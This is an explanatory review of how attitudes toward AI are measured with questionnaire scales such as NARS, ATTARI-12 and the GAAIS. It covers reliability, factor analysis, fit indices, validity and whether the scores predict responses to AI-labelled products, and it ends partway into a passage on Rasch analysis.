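# Attitudes toward artificial intelligence: how they are measured and whether they predict responses to AI products

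## What an attitude scale measures and how its quality is judged

An attitude toward artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of AI. Psychologists measure it with attitude scales, short questionnaires in which people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with statements about AI. Most of these scales are recent. In *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, Olpak (2026) searched one large database and found 51 studies since 2022 that developed, translated or tested such a scale, 42 of them from 2025 or the first half of 2026. Researchers use the scores to compare groups of people and to explain how people respond to particular AI products, such as whether they take a chatbot's advice or how they rate a painting they believe a machine made. It is still unclear how closely a person's general attitude toward AI is related to such responses. To find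 out, researchers need a sound score and a study design that can isolate what the score contributes.

### Evaluations and what goes into them

Social psychologists have defined attitudes in many ways, but the definitions share a core. *Attitudes*, a handbook chapter by Tormala and Rucker (2025) that reviews the field, defines an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target. It is general in the sense that it is a summary, which may rest on beliefs, feelings, memories or the person's own past behaviour. The evaluation can be positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and the target can be anything, from a neighbour to a tax. Two people can therefore both believe that AI will replace many office jobs and still have opposite attitudes toward AI, because only one of them welcomes the prospect.

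Psychologists have long divided the responses that make up an attitude into three kinds. Cognitive responses are beliefs about the object, affective responses are feelings toward it, and behavioural responses are intentions or tendencies to act. Olpak stresses that a response of any kind can be favourable or unfavourable. Some scale developers separate favourable items from unfavourable ones, some separate beliefs from feelings and intentions, and others add all the items into one score. Of the 51 studies, 22 used scales with two dimensions, nine used scales with one, and the rest used scales with three to six.

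Intentions fit less easily into an attitude scale than the other two components do. In the Theory of Reasoned Action, an influential account of how attitudes lead to behaviour, attitudes and social approval both influence a person's intention to act, which in turn leads to the act. A scale that counts "I intend to use AI" as part of the attitude therefore measures intention as well. If its scores correlate with AI use, part of the correlation comes from people who reported a plan and carried it out, which is a less interesting finding than a link between liking AI and using it.

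### Where the AI scales came from

Many of the first ideas for AI attitude scales, and some of the actual sentences, came from questionnaires about robots. The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura's group in Japan published in 2006, has 14 items in three separately scored groups, or subscales, covering interaction with robots, robots' influence on society, and emotions in dealings with robots. One item already concerned AI, measuring how much people would hate the idea of robots or artificial intelligences "making judgments about things". Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, took 44 items from NARS and another robot questionnaire, replaced "robots" with "AI", and added 52 new items on matters such as privacy and creative work.

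The study of AI attitudes also grew out of research on technology acceptance. The best-known theory in that field, the Technology Acceptance Model of 1989, holds that people use a computer system according to how useful and how easy to use they think it is. Olpak found that the model is among the five works that AI attitude studies most often cite together, but warns against treating acceptance and attitude as the same thing. For example, an employee may use an AI tool every day because the firm requires it and still think badly of AI.

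### From statements to a score

Most AI attitude scales offer five answers, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Some statements favour AI and others oppose it, so agreement can show either a positive or a negative attitude. Before adding up the answers, researchers therefore reverse-score the unfavourable statements. They subtract each answer from the sum of the lowest and highest possible answers, which is 6 on this scale, so strong agreement with an unfavourable statement changes from 5 to 1.

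A three-item example shows the steps. The belief item is a shortened statement from the pool that Krägeloh and colleagues tested. The feeling item comes from the ATTARI-12, a 12-item scale with one overall score. Its wording is quoted from *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety* by Juranek and Pochwatko (2026), who adapted the scale into Polish. The intention item is invented.

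| Statement | Kind of response | Person A: answer → score | Person B: answer → score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can contribute positively to the creative industries | belief, favourable | 4 → 4 | 5 → 5 |
| I have strong negative emotions about AI | feeling, unfavourable | 2 → 4 | 5 → 1 |
| I plan to use AI in my work | intention, favourable | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Average | | 4.33 | 3.67 |

Person A is consistently favourable. Person B agreed with everything, perhaps from carelessness, a habit of saying yes, or real mixed feelings. If all three statements had favoured AI, B would have scored 5, the maximum, and appeared more favourable than A. When a scale has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable items, as the ATTARI-12 does, someone who agrees with everything scores exactly 3, the midpoint.

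Tormala and Rucker distinguish indifference, where a person does not care either way, from ambivalence, where a person sees the object as both good and bad. A single average gives both people the same midpoint score of 3, which makes that score hard to interpret. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) avoids this problem by keeping its favourable and unfavourable items in separate subscales.

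Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf have argued that researchers who add up item scores are assuming, often without noticing, that every item reflects the attitude equally well, and that scores with statistically estimated weights are safer. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement*, reply that estimated weights differ from sample to sample, whereas a plain sum is calculated the same way in every study. They also cite an old result that weighted and unweighted sums correlate with other variables in nearly the same way once a scale has many items. Readers of this literature mostly need to compare studies of AI attitudes, and for that purpose the case for the plain sum looks stronger, provided that the items measure the same attitude.

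### Reliability

Any score contains some accident: a misread sentence, a bad morning, a hesitation between 3 and 4. Classical test theory writes each observed score as a true score plus an error that is unrelated to it. Reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between people:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

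Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers estimate this share indirectly. One way is to give the same people the same scale twice and correlate the results. In *Attitudes towards AI*, the article that introduced the ATTARI-12, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) tested 150 German students twice, about a month apart, and found a correlation of 0.80. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) Repeat testing captures error from the circumstances of a particular day, which a single sitting cannot. But real changes of mind between the sittings look like error, and people who remember their earlier answers make the scale look more stable than it is.

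The more common estimate needs one sitting only. Cronbach's alpha treats the items as repeated attempts to measure the same thing and measures how far people's answers to them rise and fall together. For a scale of k items,

α = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances) / (variance of the total score)]

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the variance of the total exceeds that sum and alpha rises toward 1. For example, if three items each have a variance of 1 and all correlate at 0.5, the item variances sum to 3, the total has a variance of 6, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. Twelve items with the same correlations give 0.92, even though the items are no better, because adding more items lets their errors partly cancel out.

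A high alpha partly reflects the length of a scale, and it can also reflect repetition among the items. The ATTARI-12 had an alpha of 0.93 among 490 Americans in the first study by Stein and colleagues. The Polish version had an alpha of 0.94, which Juranek and Pochwatko interpreted as a sign of strong coherence but also of possible redundancy, with several items expressing the same idea in slightly different words.

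A high alpha also does not show that the items measure one thing, although researchers often cite it as if it did. Widaman and Revelle stress this point, and a simple calculation supports it. Suppose a 20-item scale consists of two unrelated blocks of ten items, with correlations of 0.5 between items in the same block. Alpha for the whole scale is still 0.86, so a researcher who relied on alpha alone would report a reliable measure of one attitude when the scale contained two.

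### Factor analysis and model fit

To find out how many things a scale measures, researchers turn to factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could explain the correlations among the items. In the simplest model a single factor T, here the general attitude, lies behind every item:

answer to item i = intercept + loading × T + error

An item's loading is how strongly it reflects the factor. If one factor is enough to explain the answers, answers to different items should be uncorrelated among people with the same level of that factor. If some are still correlated, such as answers to a set of privacy items, that suggests an additional factor.

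In exploratory factor analysis, researchers group items based on the correlations between them, without deciding in advance which items belong to which factor. Krägeloh and colleagues report that when another group reworded the 14 NARS items for AI in 2021, the items fell into three groups in an exploratory analysis, covering attitudes to concrete uses of AI, to hypothetical uses, and to emotions and relationships with AI. Such groupings can change when a scale is used in a different setting. The original NARS has three subscales, but in *The Negative Attitudes Towards Robots Scale and reactions to robot behaviour*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues formed three new ones after giving the scale to 28 English speakers, a very small sample for this purpose.

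In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies beforehand how many factors there are and which items belong to each, then checks how well the correlations implied by this model match those in the data. The basic measure of mismatch is chi-square (χ²). For a correct model, it should be close to the degrees of freedom (df), the number of ways in which the data could have contradicted the model. With large samples, chi-square is sensitive to even trivial discrepancies, so researchers also report fit indices derived from it, two of which appear in almost every paper on AI attitude scales.

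The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for the number of respondents N:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Zero is best, and larger values mean worse fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the model's misfit against that of a baseline model in which no two items are related at all:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df of the model) / (χ² − df of the baseline)

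A CFI of 0.95 means that the model has removed 95% of the baseline's misfit. In both formulas a negative difference counts as zero.

By convention, a good model has a CFI of about 0.95 or more and an RMSEA of about 0.06 or less. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, trace these thresholds to a simulation study by Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler, who generated data only from models with three factors and 15 items. The indices also depend on sample size, the strength of the loadings and the shape of the answer distributions, so a model with the same degree of error can pass in one study and fail in another. Hu and Bentler warned against applying their thresholds everywhere. A one-factor AI scale with four or twelve items is very different from the models they simulated, so a CFI of 0.94 is not a reason to reject it.

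The ATTARI-12 results show why a scale should be checked with both alpha and factor analysis. In the American sample where alpha was 0.93, a one-factor model fitted poorly (CFI 0.85, RMSEA 0.15). Adding factors for beliefs and feelings helped little (0.89 and 0.14). When Stein and colleagues instead added a factor shared by the unfavourable items, the CFI rose to 0.98 and the RMSEA fell to 0.06 in their table, though their text gives 0.03. These differences are large enough that the conclusion does not depend on the exact threshold for good fit. People's overall attitude evidently does not fully explain their answers to the unfavourable items. The cause may be the phrasing, or disliking AI may be partly separate from liking it. Fit indices cannot be used to distinguish these explanations because both lead to the same pattern of correlations.

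Krägeloh and colleagues found a similar split between favourable and unfavourable items using a different technique. They reverse-scored the unfavourable items in their pool of 96, analysed all the items together, and repeatedly removed those that fitted worst. The 14 items left were all favourable to AI. The researchers judged that set too one-sided to represent attitudes, so they started again and analysed the favourable and unfavourable items separately.

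### Validity

A scale can be reliable and have a clean factor structure yet measure something other than the attitude it is named after. Evidence of validity comes from the scale's correlations with other variables.

Convergent validity means that scores correlate with measures of related things. ATTARI-12 scores correlated at 0.60 with attitudes toward voice assistants such as Alexa and at 0.68 with attitudes toward robots. Discriminant validity means that scores do not correlate much with measures of things that should be distinct. People may answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, but ATTARI-12 scores correlated at only 0.04 with a measure of that tendency. Krägeloh and colleagues checked whether their scales merely picked up low mood, and found weak relations with depression, anxiety and stress. Discriminant validity is harder to judge when two concepts are closely related.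 The Polish study found a moderate negative correlation between attitude toward AI and anxiety about AI, and there is no agreed rule for how strong a correlation must be before two scales count as measuring the same thing.

Convergent evidence is the easiest kind to collect and is easy to overrate. A person who rates AI as good will probably also rate voice assistants as good when both questions come in the same sitting with similar answer options. Predictive validity is a harder test because scores must predict a separate response, ideally one given later and in another form, such as a choice, an action, or a rating of an actual product.

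*Exploratory Investigation into Influence of Negative Attitudes toward Robots on Human-Robot Interaction*, a December 2006 chapter by Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, reports an early test of whether an attitude scale predicts behavior toward robots. In a laboratory, 38 Japanese students filled in the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), and each then met a 120 cm tall robot alone. Cameras recorded where the students stood and how long they took to speak to the robot, answer its question, and touch it when it told them to. Students with more negative attitudes toward interacting with robots took longer to start talking, and the attitude score accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Nomura and colleagues concluded that NARS has predictive validity for avoidance of robots.

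That conclusion went further than the results supported. Students who worried more about robots' influence on society touched the robot sooner, which is the opposite of avoidance. The team tested four behaviours in the whole sample and again in men and women separately, so a relation had many chances to appear by luck. Their previous experiment had found no significant relation for the same behaviours. They suggested that the room, the procedure or people's growing familiarity with robots might explain the difference, but chance would also explain it.

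### What it means to predict a response to a product

Psychologists have long found that attitudes are only weakly linked to single acts. In 1934 Richard LaPiere compared what American hotel and restaurant owners reported about serving Chinese guests with what they did when a young Chinese couple arrived. Their stated attitudes were far more hostile than their conduct. Later studies found enough similar gaps that some psychologists questioned whether attitudes were worth measuring.

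Attitudes predict behaviour well when both are equally general or equally specific. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein called this the principle of compatibility, and it is the explanation that has lasted best. In the classic 1974 demonstration, described by Tormala and Rucker, Fishbein and Ajzen measured attitudes toward being religious along with 100 religious behaviours, such as praying before meals and giving money to religious institutions. The general attitude predicted any one behaviour poorly but predicted the total across all 100 very well. Each behaviour has its own causes, such as a family habit or a tight budget, and these average out in the total.

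By this principle, a general score should help predict how a person responds across many AI products. It should predict much less about the response to one poem or one piece of medical advice, because the quality of the poem or the stakes of the decision also matter. Similarly, attitudes toward using a specific AI tutor should predict its use better than general attitudes toward AI do. A small correlation between a general scale and a single rating therefore does not prove that the scale is bad, but it does limit what the scale can be used for. A scale that correlates at 0.3 with ratings accounts for 9% of their variation.

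In this literature, "predict" usually means that attitude scores are statistically associated with responses, whether or not the attitude caused them. The association depends heavily on what raters believed about where the product came from.

### Source hidden, source guessed, source assigned

In some studies, people rate works without being told who or what made them. A researcher may find that people who like AI give higher ratings to AI-made pictures. But unless the raters suspected AI, their opinion of it had no obvious way to affect their ratings. They may like that style of picture or rate all pictures generously. To test whether the difference is specific to AI-made pictures, the researcher needs the same people to rate human-made pictures too.

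Researchers can ask raters to guess whether a person or an AI made each work, then relate the guesses to the ratings. But raters form these beliefs while looking at the work. Someone who finds a picture lifeless may therefore guess that an AI made it, so a link between AI guesses and low ratings doesn't show which caused the other. People who dislike AI may also be quicker to attribute bad work to it.

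Assigning the source label at random removes the ambiguity. The researcher shows all raters the same content, but tells a randomly chosen group that a person made it and the rest that an AI did. Any systematic difference in ratings must then come from the label, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. If the AI label lowers the ratings, the size of the drop is the AI label penalty. The method is somewhat artificial, because raters may not believe the label, and people outside the laboratory often see AI work with no label.

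### The moderation equation

Only the assigned-label design allows a direct test of whether attitude changes the penalty. Statisticians call such a change moderation: the size of one effect depends on the level of another variable. The usual model is a regression equation,

rating = b0 + b1(label) + b2(attitude) + b3(label × attitude)

where label is 0 for "human" and 1 for "AI", and attitude is the person's score minus the sample average. With this coding b0 is the rating that a person of average attitude gives to a work with the human label. The coefficient b1 is the change when the same person sees the AI label, so a penalty makes it negative. The coefficient b2 is the slope of attitude for works with the human label, and b3 is the amount by which that slope changes under the AI label. Subtracting the average matters: if researchers enter raw scores from 1 to 5, b1 becomes the penalty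 for a person with an attitude of 0, a score that nobody can have.

Suppose b0 is 5.0, b1 is −0.6 and b2 is 0.4 on a seven-point rating scale. The table gives the ratings for people one point below and one point above the average attitude, first with b3 at zero and then at 0.3.

| b3 | Attitude | Human label | AI label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one point below average | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
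| 0 | one point above average | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | one point below average | 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | one point above average | 5.4 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

In the upper half of the table, people who like AI rate both AI-labelled and human-labelled works 0.8 points higher than people who dislike it, and both groups rate works 0.6 points lower when they are labelled as AI. A study that showed only AI-labelled works would miss this pattern and report the 0.8-point difference as proof that attitudes toward AI shape responses to AI art. The coefficient b2 may reflect only a habit of giving high ratings, which would raise a person's scores on both the attitude scale and the rating scale, particularly if the attitude items all favour AI. In the lower half, the AI label lowers ratings three times as much among people who dislike AI as among people who like it. A general habit of rating high or low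 cannot easily produce that difference, because it would affect ratings under both labels.

A b3 near zero may not mean that moderation is absent, because many studies that report no moderation are too small to detect a modest effect. The coefficient is the difference between two slopes, one for each label. When each person sees only one label, each slope is estimated from half the raters, and the standard error of b3 is about twice that of a single slope fitted to everyone. Detecting an interaction therefore requires about four times as many people as detecting an overall attitude effect of the same size, and even more if the attitude scale is unreliable.

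Even a clear b3 doesn't prove that liking AI shrinks the penalty. People are randomly assigned a label but not an attitude, and those who like AI may also be younger or know more about how it works. Any of these differences could explain the smaller penalty. It also matters when attitudes are measured, since a person who fills in the attitude scale after rating a bad poem labeled "AI" may report an attitude that the poem has just lowered.

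The equation also assumes that each extra point of attitude changes the penalty by the same amount. Tormala and Rucker describe a study of American congressional elections in which voting did not follow this pattern. The chance that people voted for a candidate rose steeply as their attitude went from slightly negative to slightly positive, but changed little between mild and strong approval. If responses to AI labels work the same way, people near the midpoint of the scale matter most for b3, and indifferent and ambivalent people get the same score there.

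## The GAAIS: separate scores for favourable and unfavourable views

In *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2020), Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, psychologists at the University of Chester, argued that existing questionnaires about technology fitted AI badly. Most concern products that people choose for themselves, such as phones, but an employer, a bank or a government often makes the choice to use AI, and everyone else has to accept it. Schepman and Rodway therefore wrote statements about AI's effects on society as well as about people's own wish to use it. The GAAIS has 20 statements and gives separate scores for the favourable and unfavourable ones. Some researchers add the two scores together, against the developers' advice.

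### From 32 statements to 20

Schepman and Rodway identified recurring hopes and fears in earlier surveys, expert opinions and studies of news coverage, then wrote 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable statements. In May 2019 they gave all 32 statements to 100 working adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. One man failed all 11 attention checks, so the analysis covers 99 people.

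They first cut seven items from the list because these were almost unrelated to several of the others. An exploratory factor analysis of the remaining 25 suggested two factors. They then cut four items with loadings below 0.4 and one that reflected both factors about equally. This left 12 favourable items on one factor and eight unfavourable items on the other. The two factors accounted for about 41% of the variation in answers and, with the unfavourable items reverse-scored, correlated at 0.59.

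A correlation of that size could mean that one general attitude underlies both groups of items, and Schepman and Rodway tested for this. A single general factor accounted for 48% of the variation the items shared, far below the 85% that researchers usually require before treating a scale as one-dimensional. A second index was 0.67, also well below its cut-off of 0.95. These results are the statistical basis for their advice to report two scores.

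Item selection left the two most common personal worries out of the negative subscale. Of the 99 people, 75 agreed that AI threatens job security and 67 were concerned about AI applications mining their data, but neither item loaded on the negative factor. Only 21 found AI sinister, yet that item stayed and later proved the strongest in the subscale. This is reasonable for measuring differences between people, since a worry that enthusiasts and critics share does little to tell them apart. But because the subscale leaves out some common concerns, someone who expects AI to wipe out jobs can still get a very favourable score on it.

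The retained items also differ in subject. The favourable ones are mostly about usefulness, while the unfavourable ones are mostly about unease and pessimistic expectations, such as AI taking control of people. A difference between someone's two scores may therefore partly reflect a difference between what they think AI is good for and how it makes them feel.

### Testing the two factors on new people

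The earlier factor analysis had a small sample of 99 people and used the same answers to choose the items and to find the factors, so its results could reflect chance features of that sample. In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2022) therefore ran a confirmatory factor analysis on 304 other UK adults, surveyed in March and June 2021. They assigned the 12 favourable items to one factor and the eight unfavourable items to another, and allowed the factors to correlate.

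The model fitted well, with a CFI of 0.987 and an RMSEA of 0.032. Chi-square was 223 on 169 degrees of freedom, a small but statistically significant misfit. Alpha was 0.88 for the positive subscale and 0.82 for the negative one. Eight of the 20 items illustrate the content. Means are on a scale from 1 to 5, and a higher mean on a negative item shows more disagreement with it.

| Item | Subscale | Loading | Mean score |
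|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" | positive | 0.80 | 4.10 |
| "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence" | positive | 0.67 | 4.28 |
| "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job" | positive | 0.65 | 2.89 |
| "Artificially intelligent systems can perform better than humans" | positive | 0.50 | 3.41 |
| "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" | negative | 0.85 | 3.44 |
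| "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" | negative | 0.71 | 3.04 |
| "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people" | negative | 0.48 | 2.67 |
| "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" | negative | 0.31 | 2.94 |

Schepman and Rodway also fitted a model with a single factor behind all 20 items. They compared the two models using the expected cross-validation index, which estimates how badly a model fitted to one sample would match another sample of the same size. The two-factor model did better, with an index of 1.01 against 2.31 for the one-factor model. Because both models were fitted to the same answers, this comparison avoids the dispute over what counts as good fit in absolute terms. The second factor could still come from negative wording, since neither model included a separate wording effect like the one that improved the fit of the ATTARI-12.

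The two subscale scores correlated at 0.397, so they shared about 16% of their variation. The estimated correlation between the underlying factors was somewhat higher, at 0.49, because the model removes random error in the scores. On either figure, how much people value the benefits of AI explains less than a quarter of the variation in their concern.

In July 2021 the researchers repeated the analysis with 300 more people. They had noticed that people reading quickly could confuse "strongly agree" with "somewhat agree", so they shortened the second option to "agree". The two-factor model fitted even better (CFI 0.998, RMSEA 0.011), the single-factor model again fitted much worse, and the subscales correlated at 0.48. The averages hardly changed. The positive mean was 3.60 in both 2019 and early 2021 and 3.61 in July 2021, while the negative mean was 2.93, then 3.10, then 3.14. The same team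 ran both replications within a few months, in the same country and on the same recruitment platform, but the results make it unlikely that the two factors appeared only by chance in the first sample of 99 people.

The item on AI errors has the lowest loading in the negative subscale, at 0.31, which means that the negative factor explains only about a tenth of the variation in answers to it. Schepman and Rodway kept it because removing it hardly changed the fit of the model, and because it had loaded at 0.47 in the first sample, so the low value might have been a quirk of the second. They also wanted the scale to cover trust, in the sense of confidence that a system will do its job, and thought the item could be useful on its own, for example in research on publicised AI failures. In July 2021 its loading was 0.37, still the lowest in the subscale. This is probably because the item concerns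 performance, while the items with the highest loadings concern dread. A person can think that AI systems often get things wrong without finding them sinister, and may even find them less threatening for that reason.

Two of the positive items create a different problem for predicting behaviour, because they measure whether people are interested in using AI in daily life and would like to use it at work. These items had the two highest loadings in the positive subscale in July 2021. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 878 Chinese nurses in *Mechanisms of nurses’ AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* and found that GAAIS scores were closely related to the intention to use AI. But one of the two questions measuring that intention was whether the nurses were willing to use AI to help with learning and work. This nearly repeats a GAAIS item, so some of the correlation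 comes from the overlap between the questions.

### Attitudes to AI and attitudes to technology

If GAAIS scores only recorded how people feel about new technology in general, a separate AI scale would be pointless. Schepman and Rodway checked this with the Technology Readiness Index, an established questionnaire on how ready people are to take up new consumer technologies. The version they used has 18 items in four subscales. Innovativeness is about keeping up with new developments, and Optimism is about the benefits of technology, such as more control over daily life. Discomfort covers the feeling that ordinary people cannot easily use technical systems, and Insecurity covers distrust of things like online payments. The researchers reverse-scored the last two, so a high score on any subscale is favourable to technology. The 304 people in the first 2021 sample gave these correlations:

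| | Innovativeness | Optimism | Discomfort | Insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive GAAIS | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Negative GAAIS | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Enthusiasm for AI correlates mainly with enthusiasm for technology, and worry about AI with worry about technology. But part of this pattern could come from some respondents' tendency to agree with every statement, which strengthens correlations between subscales of the same direction and weakens the others.

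Together, the Index's four technology subscales accounted for 38.9% of the variation in positive GAAIS scores and 20.4% in negative ones. Judging by the alphas, random error makes up roughly another 12% and 18%. The rest, about half of the variation in positive scores and three fifths in negative scores, reflects consistent differences between people that the Index does not capture. These shares are somewhat too high because the Index also contains measurement error, but concern about AI is still clearly more than a general dislike of technology.

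Later data only partly supported one of the original arguments for the scale. Schepman and Rodway had predicted that GAAIS scores would be more closely related to the technology subscales about society (Optimism and Insecurity) than to those about personal experience (Innovativeness and Discomfort), because other people usually decide where AI is used. In the 2019 sample, only the two societal subscales independently predicted GAAIS scores, which Schepman and Rodway took as support. In the larger 2021 sample, Innovativeness and Discomfort both helped to predict positive scores, and Discomfort was the strongest predictor of negative scores. The first sample was probably too small to show these relations. Optimism still predicted positive scores much better than Innovativeness did, but overall the later results depended more on whether a subscale was favourable or unfavourable than on whether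 it concerned society or the self.

### Personality and trust

The 300 people who took part in July 2021 also filled in a 30-item personality questionnaire and two trust scales. The questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, open-mindedness and negative emotionality (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). One trust scale measures distrust of corporations, with items such as "Corporations are driven by greed", and the other measures trust in people generally. Schepman and Rodway entered these scores into a regression for each subscale, along with age, gender, education and computer expertise.

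The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of −0.22 means that a predictor value one standard deviation higher goes with an attitude subscale score 0.22 standard deviations lower, when everything else in the model is held constant. Asterisks mark statistically significant coefficients.

| Predictor | Positive GAAIS | Negative GAAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.33* | −0.14* |
| Being female | −0.14* | −0.11 |
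| Computer expertise | 0.17* | 0.15* |
| Extraversion | −0.22* | −0.21* |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | 0.13* |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | 0.18* |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Negative emotionality | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Corporate distrust | −0.16* | −0.32* |
| General trust | 0.16* | 0.07 |

The full model explained 24.1% of the variation in positive scores and 22.3% in negative scores. Demographic variables alone explained 14.3% of the variation in positive scores but only 2.5% in negative scores. Someone 30 years older than another person with the same traits would score about half a point lower on the positive subscale and a quarter of a point lower on the negative one. Personality and trust accounted for most of the explained variation in negative scores, each adding about ten percentage points.

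Introverts had more favourable scores on both subscales. Schepman and Rodway suggest that introverts welcome technology that lets them get things done without dealing with people. One positive item is about preferring an AI system to a human for routine transactions, which would directly produce part of the relation on the positive subscale. However, no negative item is about such a preference, and the coefficient for the negative subscale is almost as large. Earlier studies of technology had conflicting results, so the researchers had set out two opposite hypotheses about extraversion, and a clear result in either direction would have supported one of them.

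Distrust of corporations was the strongest predictor of negative scores. Here too, the items overlap in content. Two of the eight negative statements are that organisations use AI unethically and that AI is used to spy on people, and anyone who thinks corporations are greedy is likely to agree with at least the first. The smaller relation with positive scores is more informative, because no positive item mentions companies' conduct. It suggests that people who distrust corporations also find the benefits of AI less attractive.

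General trust in people predicted positive scores but not negative ones. Schepman and Rodway explain this by proposing that the public credits individuals with the benefits of AI and blames corporations for the harm. But the data provide little evidence that the two subscales differ in this way. The coefficients are 0.16 and 0.07, and the confidence intervals around the underlying estimates overlap widely, so the relation may well be the same for both. Schepman and Rodway also expected open-minded people to be more enthusiastic and anxious people to be more concerned, but found no clear evidence of either.

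### Reading the negative subscale

The name of the negative subscale can be misleading because its items are reverse-scored. A high score means that the person disagreed with the unfavourable statements, so someone who averages 4.5 on "negative attitudes" has few concerns about AI. The 2021 mean was 3.10, so respondents on balance disagreed with these statements very slightly more than they agreed.

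Horasan, Ergin and Şenarabacı (2026), in *Determinants of medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, explain the scoring correctly, but their results are still easy to misread. Among 198 final-year medical students in Türkiye, those who knew the image generator Midjourney had significantly higher "negative attitude scores" than those who did not. This means they had fewer concerns about AI, although the label suggests more. The students averaged 45.0 on the positive subscale and 26.4 on the negative one, but these totals are hard to compare because the subscales have 12 and eight items respectively. The averages per item are 3.75 and 3.30, both on the favourable side.

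This confusion sometimes appears in a paper's own description of its method. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* (2026), a study in China, first describes higher scores as indicating stronger endorsement of positive or negative views. A few sentences later, it describes higher scores on either subscale as reflecting more favourable attitudes. Only the second description can be right for the negative subscale, and a reader who relied on the first would interpret every result for that subscale backwards.

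Schepman and Rodway describe high scorers as "forgiving" toward the negative aspects of AI. This gets the direction right, but "less concerned" is a safer reading because the items do not measure forgiveness. A person who disagrees that AI is dangerous sees little danger to forgive. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but accepts the risk for the sake of the benefits would agree with the statement and get a low score.

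### What a single total hides

The GAAIS instructions are to average the 12 positive items and the eight negative items separately, without combining the two scores. A combined score could hide differences between respondents. Suppose Person C is excited by AI and also frightened of it, while Person D is lukewarm about the benefits and sees little to fear. Both could get the same combined score.

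| | Positive: sum (average) | Negative, reverse-scored: sum (average) | Total of 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person C | 54 (4.50) | 14 (1.75) | 68 |
| Person D | 36 (3.00) | 32 (4.00) | 68 |

C and D have the same total score, but C might pay for an AI assistant and campaign against AI surveillance, while D might do neither. A researcher who used only the total to predict these responses would have to make the same prediction for both.

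A total score also gives the positive items more influence, because there are 12 of them and only eight negative ones. A careless respondent who marks "strongly agree" on every item gets 68, which looks mildly favourable because the midpoint of the range from 20 to 100 is 60.

Total scores are nevertheless common in research on nurses. Zeng and colleagues added up all 20 items and reported an average of 69.3. *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses* (2026) praises the GAAIS because its two dimensions can capture fear of AI that a one-dimensional scale would miss, but then defines a total score from 20 to 100. *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses* (2026) also uses a total, from a 15-item Chinese version.

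The reliability figures in the nursing studies contain a warning. Zeng and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.952 for the positive subscale, 0.955 for the negative one and 0.903 for all 20 items together. More items normally raise alpha, so a lower value for the longer scale is odd. If the items have similar variances, the alphas can be turned back into average correlations between items:

average correlation = α / [k − (k − 1) × α]

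This gives an average correlation of 0.62 among the 12 positive items, 0.73 among the eight negative items and 0.32 across all 190 possible pairs. The 94 pairs within the subscales are enough to produce that overall average, so the average correlation for the 96 pairs that join a positive item to a negative one is about zero. The same calculation for the 15-item version, with alphas of 0.928, 0.927 and 0.865, also gives about zero. The favourable and unfavourable scores were therefore almost uncorrelated in these samples, and the total was the sum of two unrelated quantities, despite its high alpha.

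The two scores were at least moderately related among the British participants, so a total would lose less information there. Researchers who want one number can check how much it loses by entering both subscales in the same regression. Adding the subscales together does little harm if their coefficients are similar, but it obscures the result if only one of them predicts the response. This check is possible in studies that keep the scores separate, such as *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), in which people used guidance to judge whether faces were real or synthetic.

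### The ten-item version

The 20-item GAAIS is long for a survey in which attitude to AI is one variable among many. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2026) cut it to ten items and kept the two subscales. They chose the items using confirmatory factor analysis, Rasch analysis and their own judgement of what the items mean. The data came from three earlier samples of about 300 people each, from 2021 and 2022.

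Rasch analysis, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised for ability tests, places people and items on the same line. In a test of ability, a person's position is how able the person is and an item's position is how hard the question is. In an attitude scale, an item is "hard" if only people with a very favourable attitude agree with it. For a statement with two possible answers, agree or disagree, the model is

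log-odds of agreeing = person's attitude − item's difficulty

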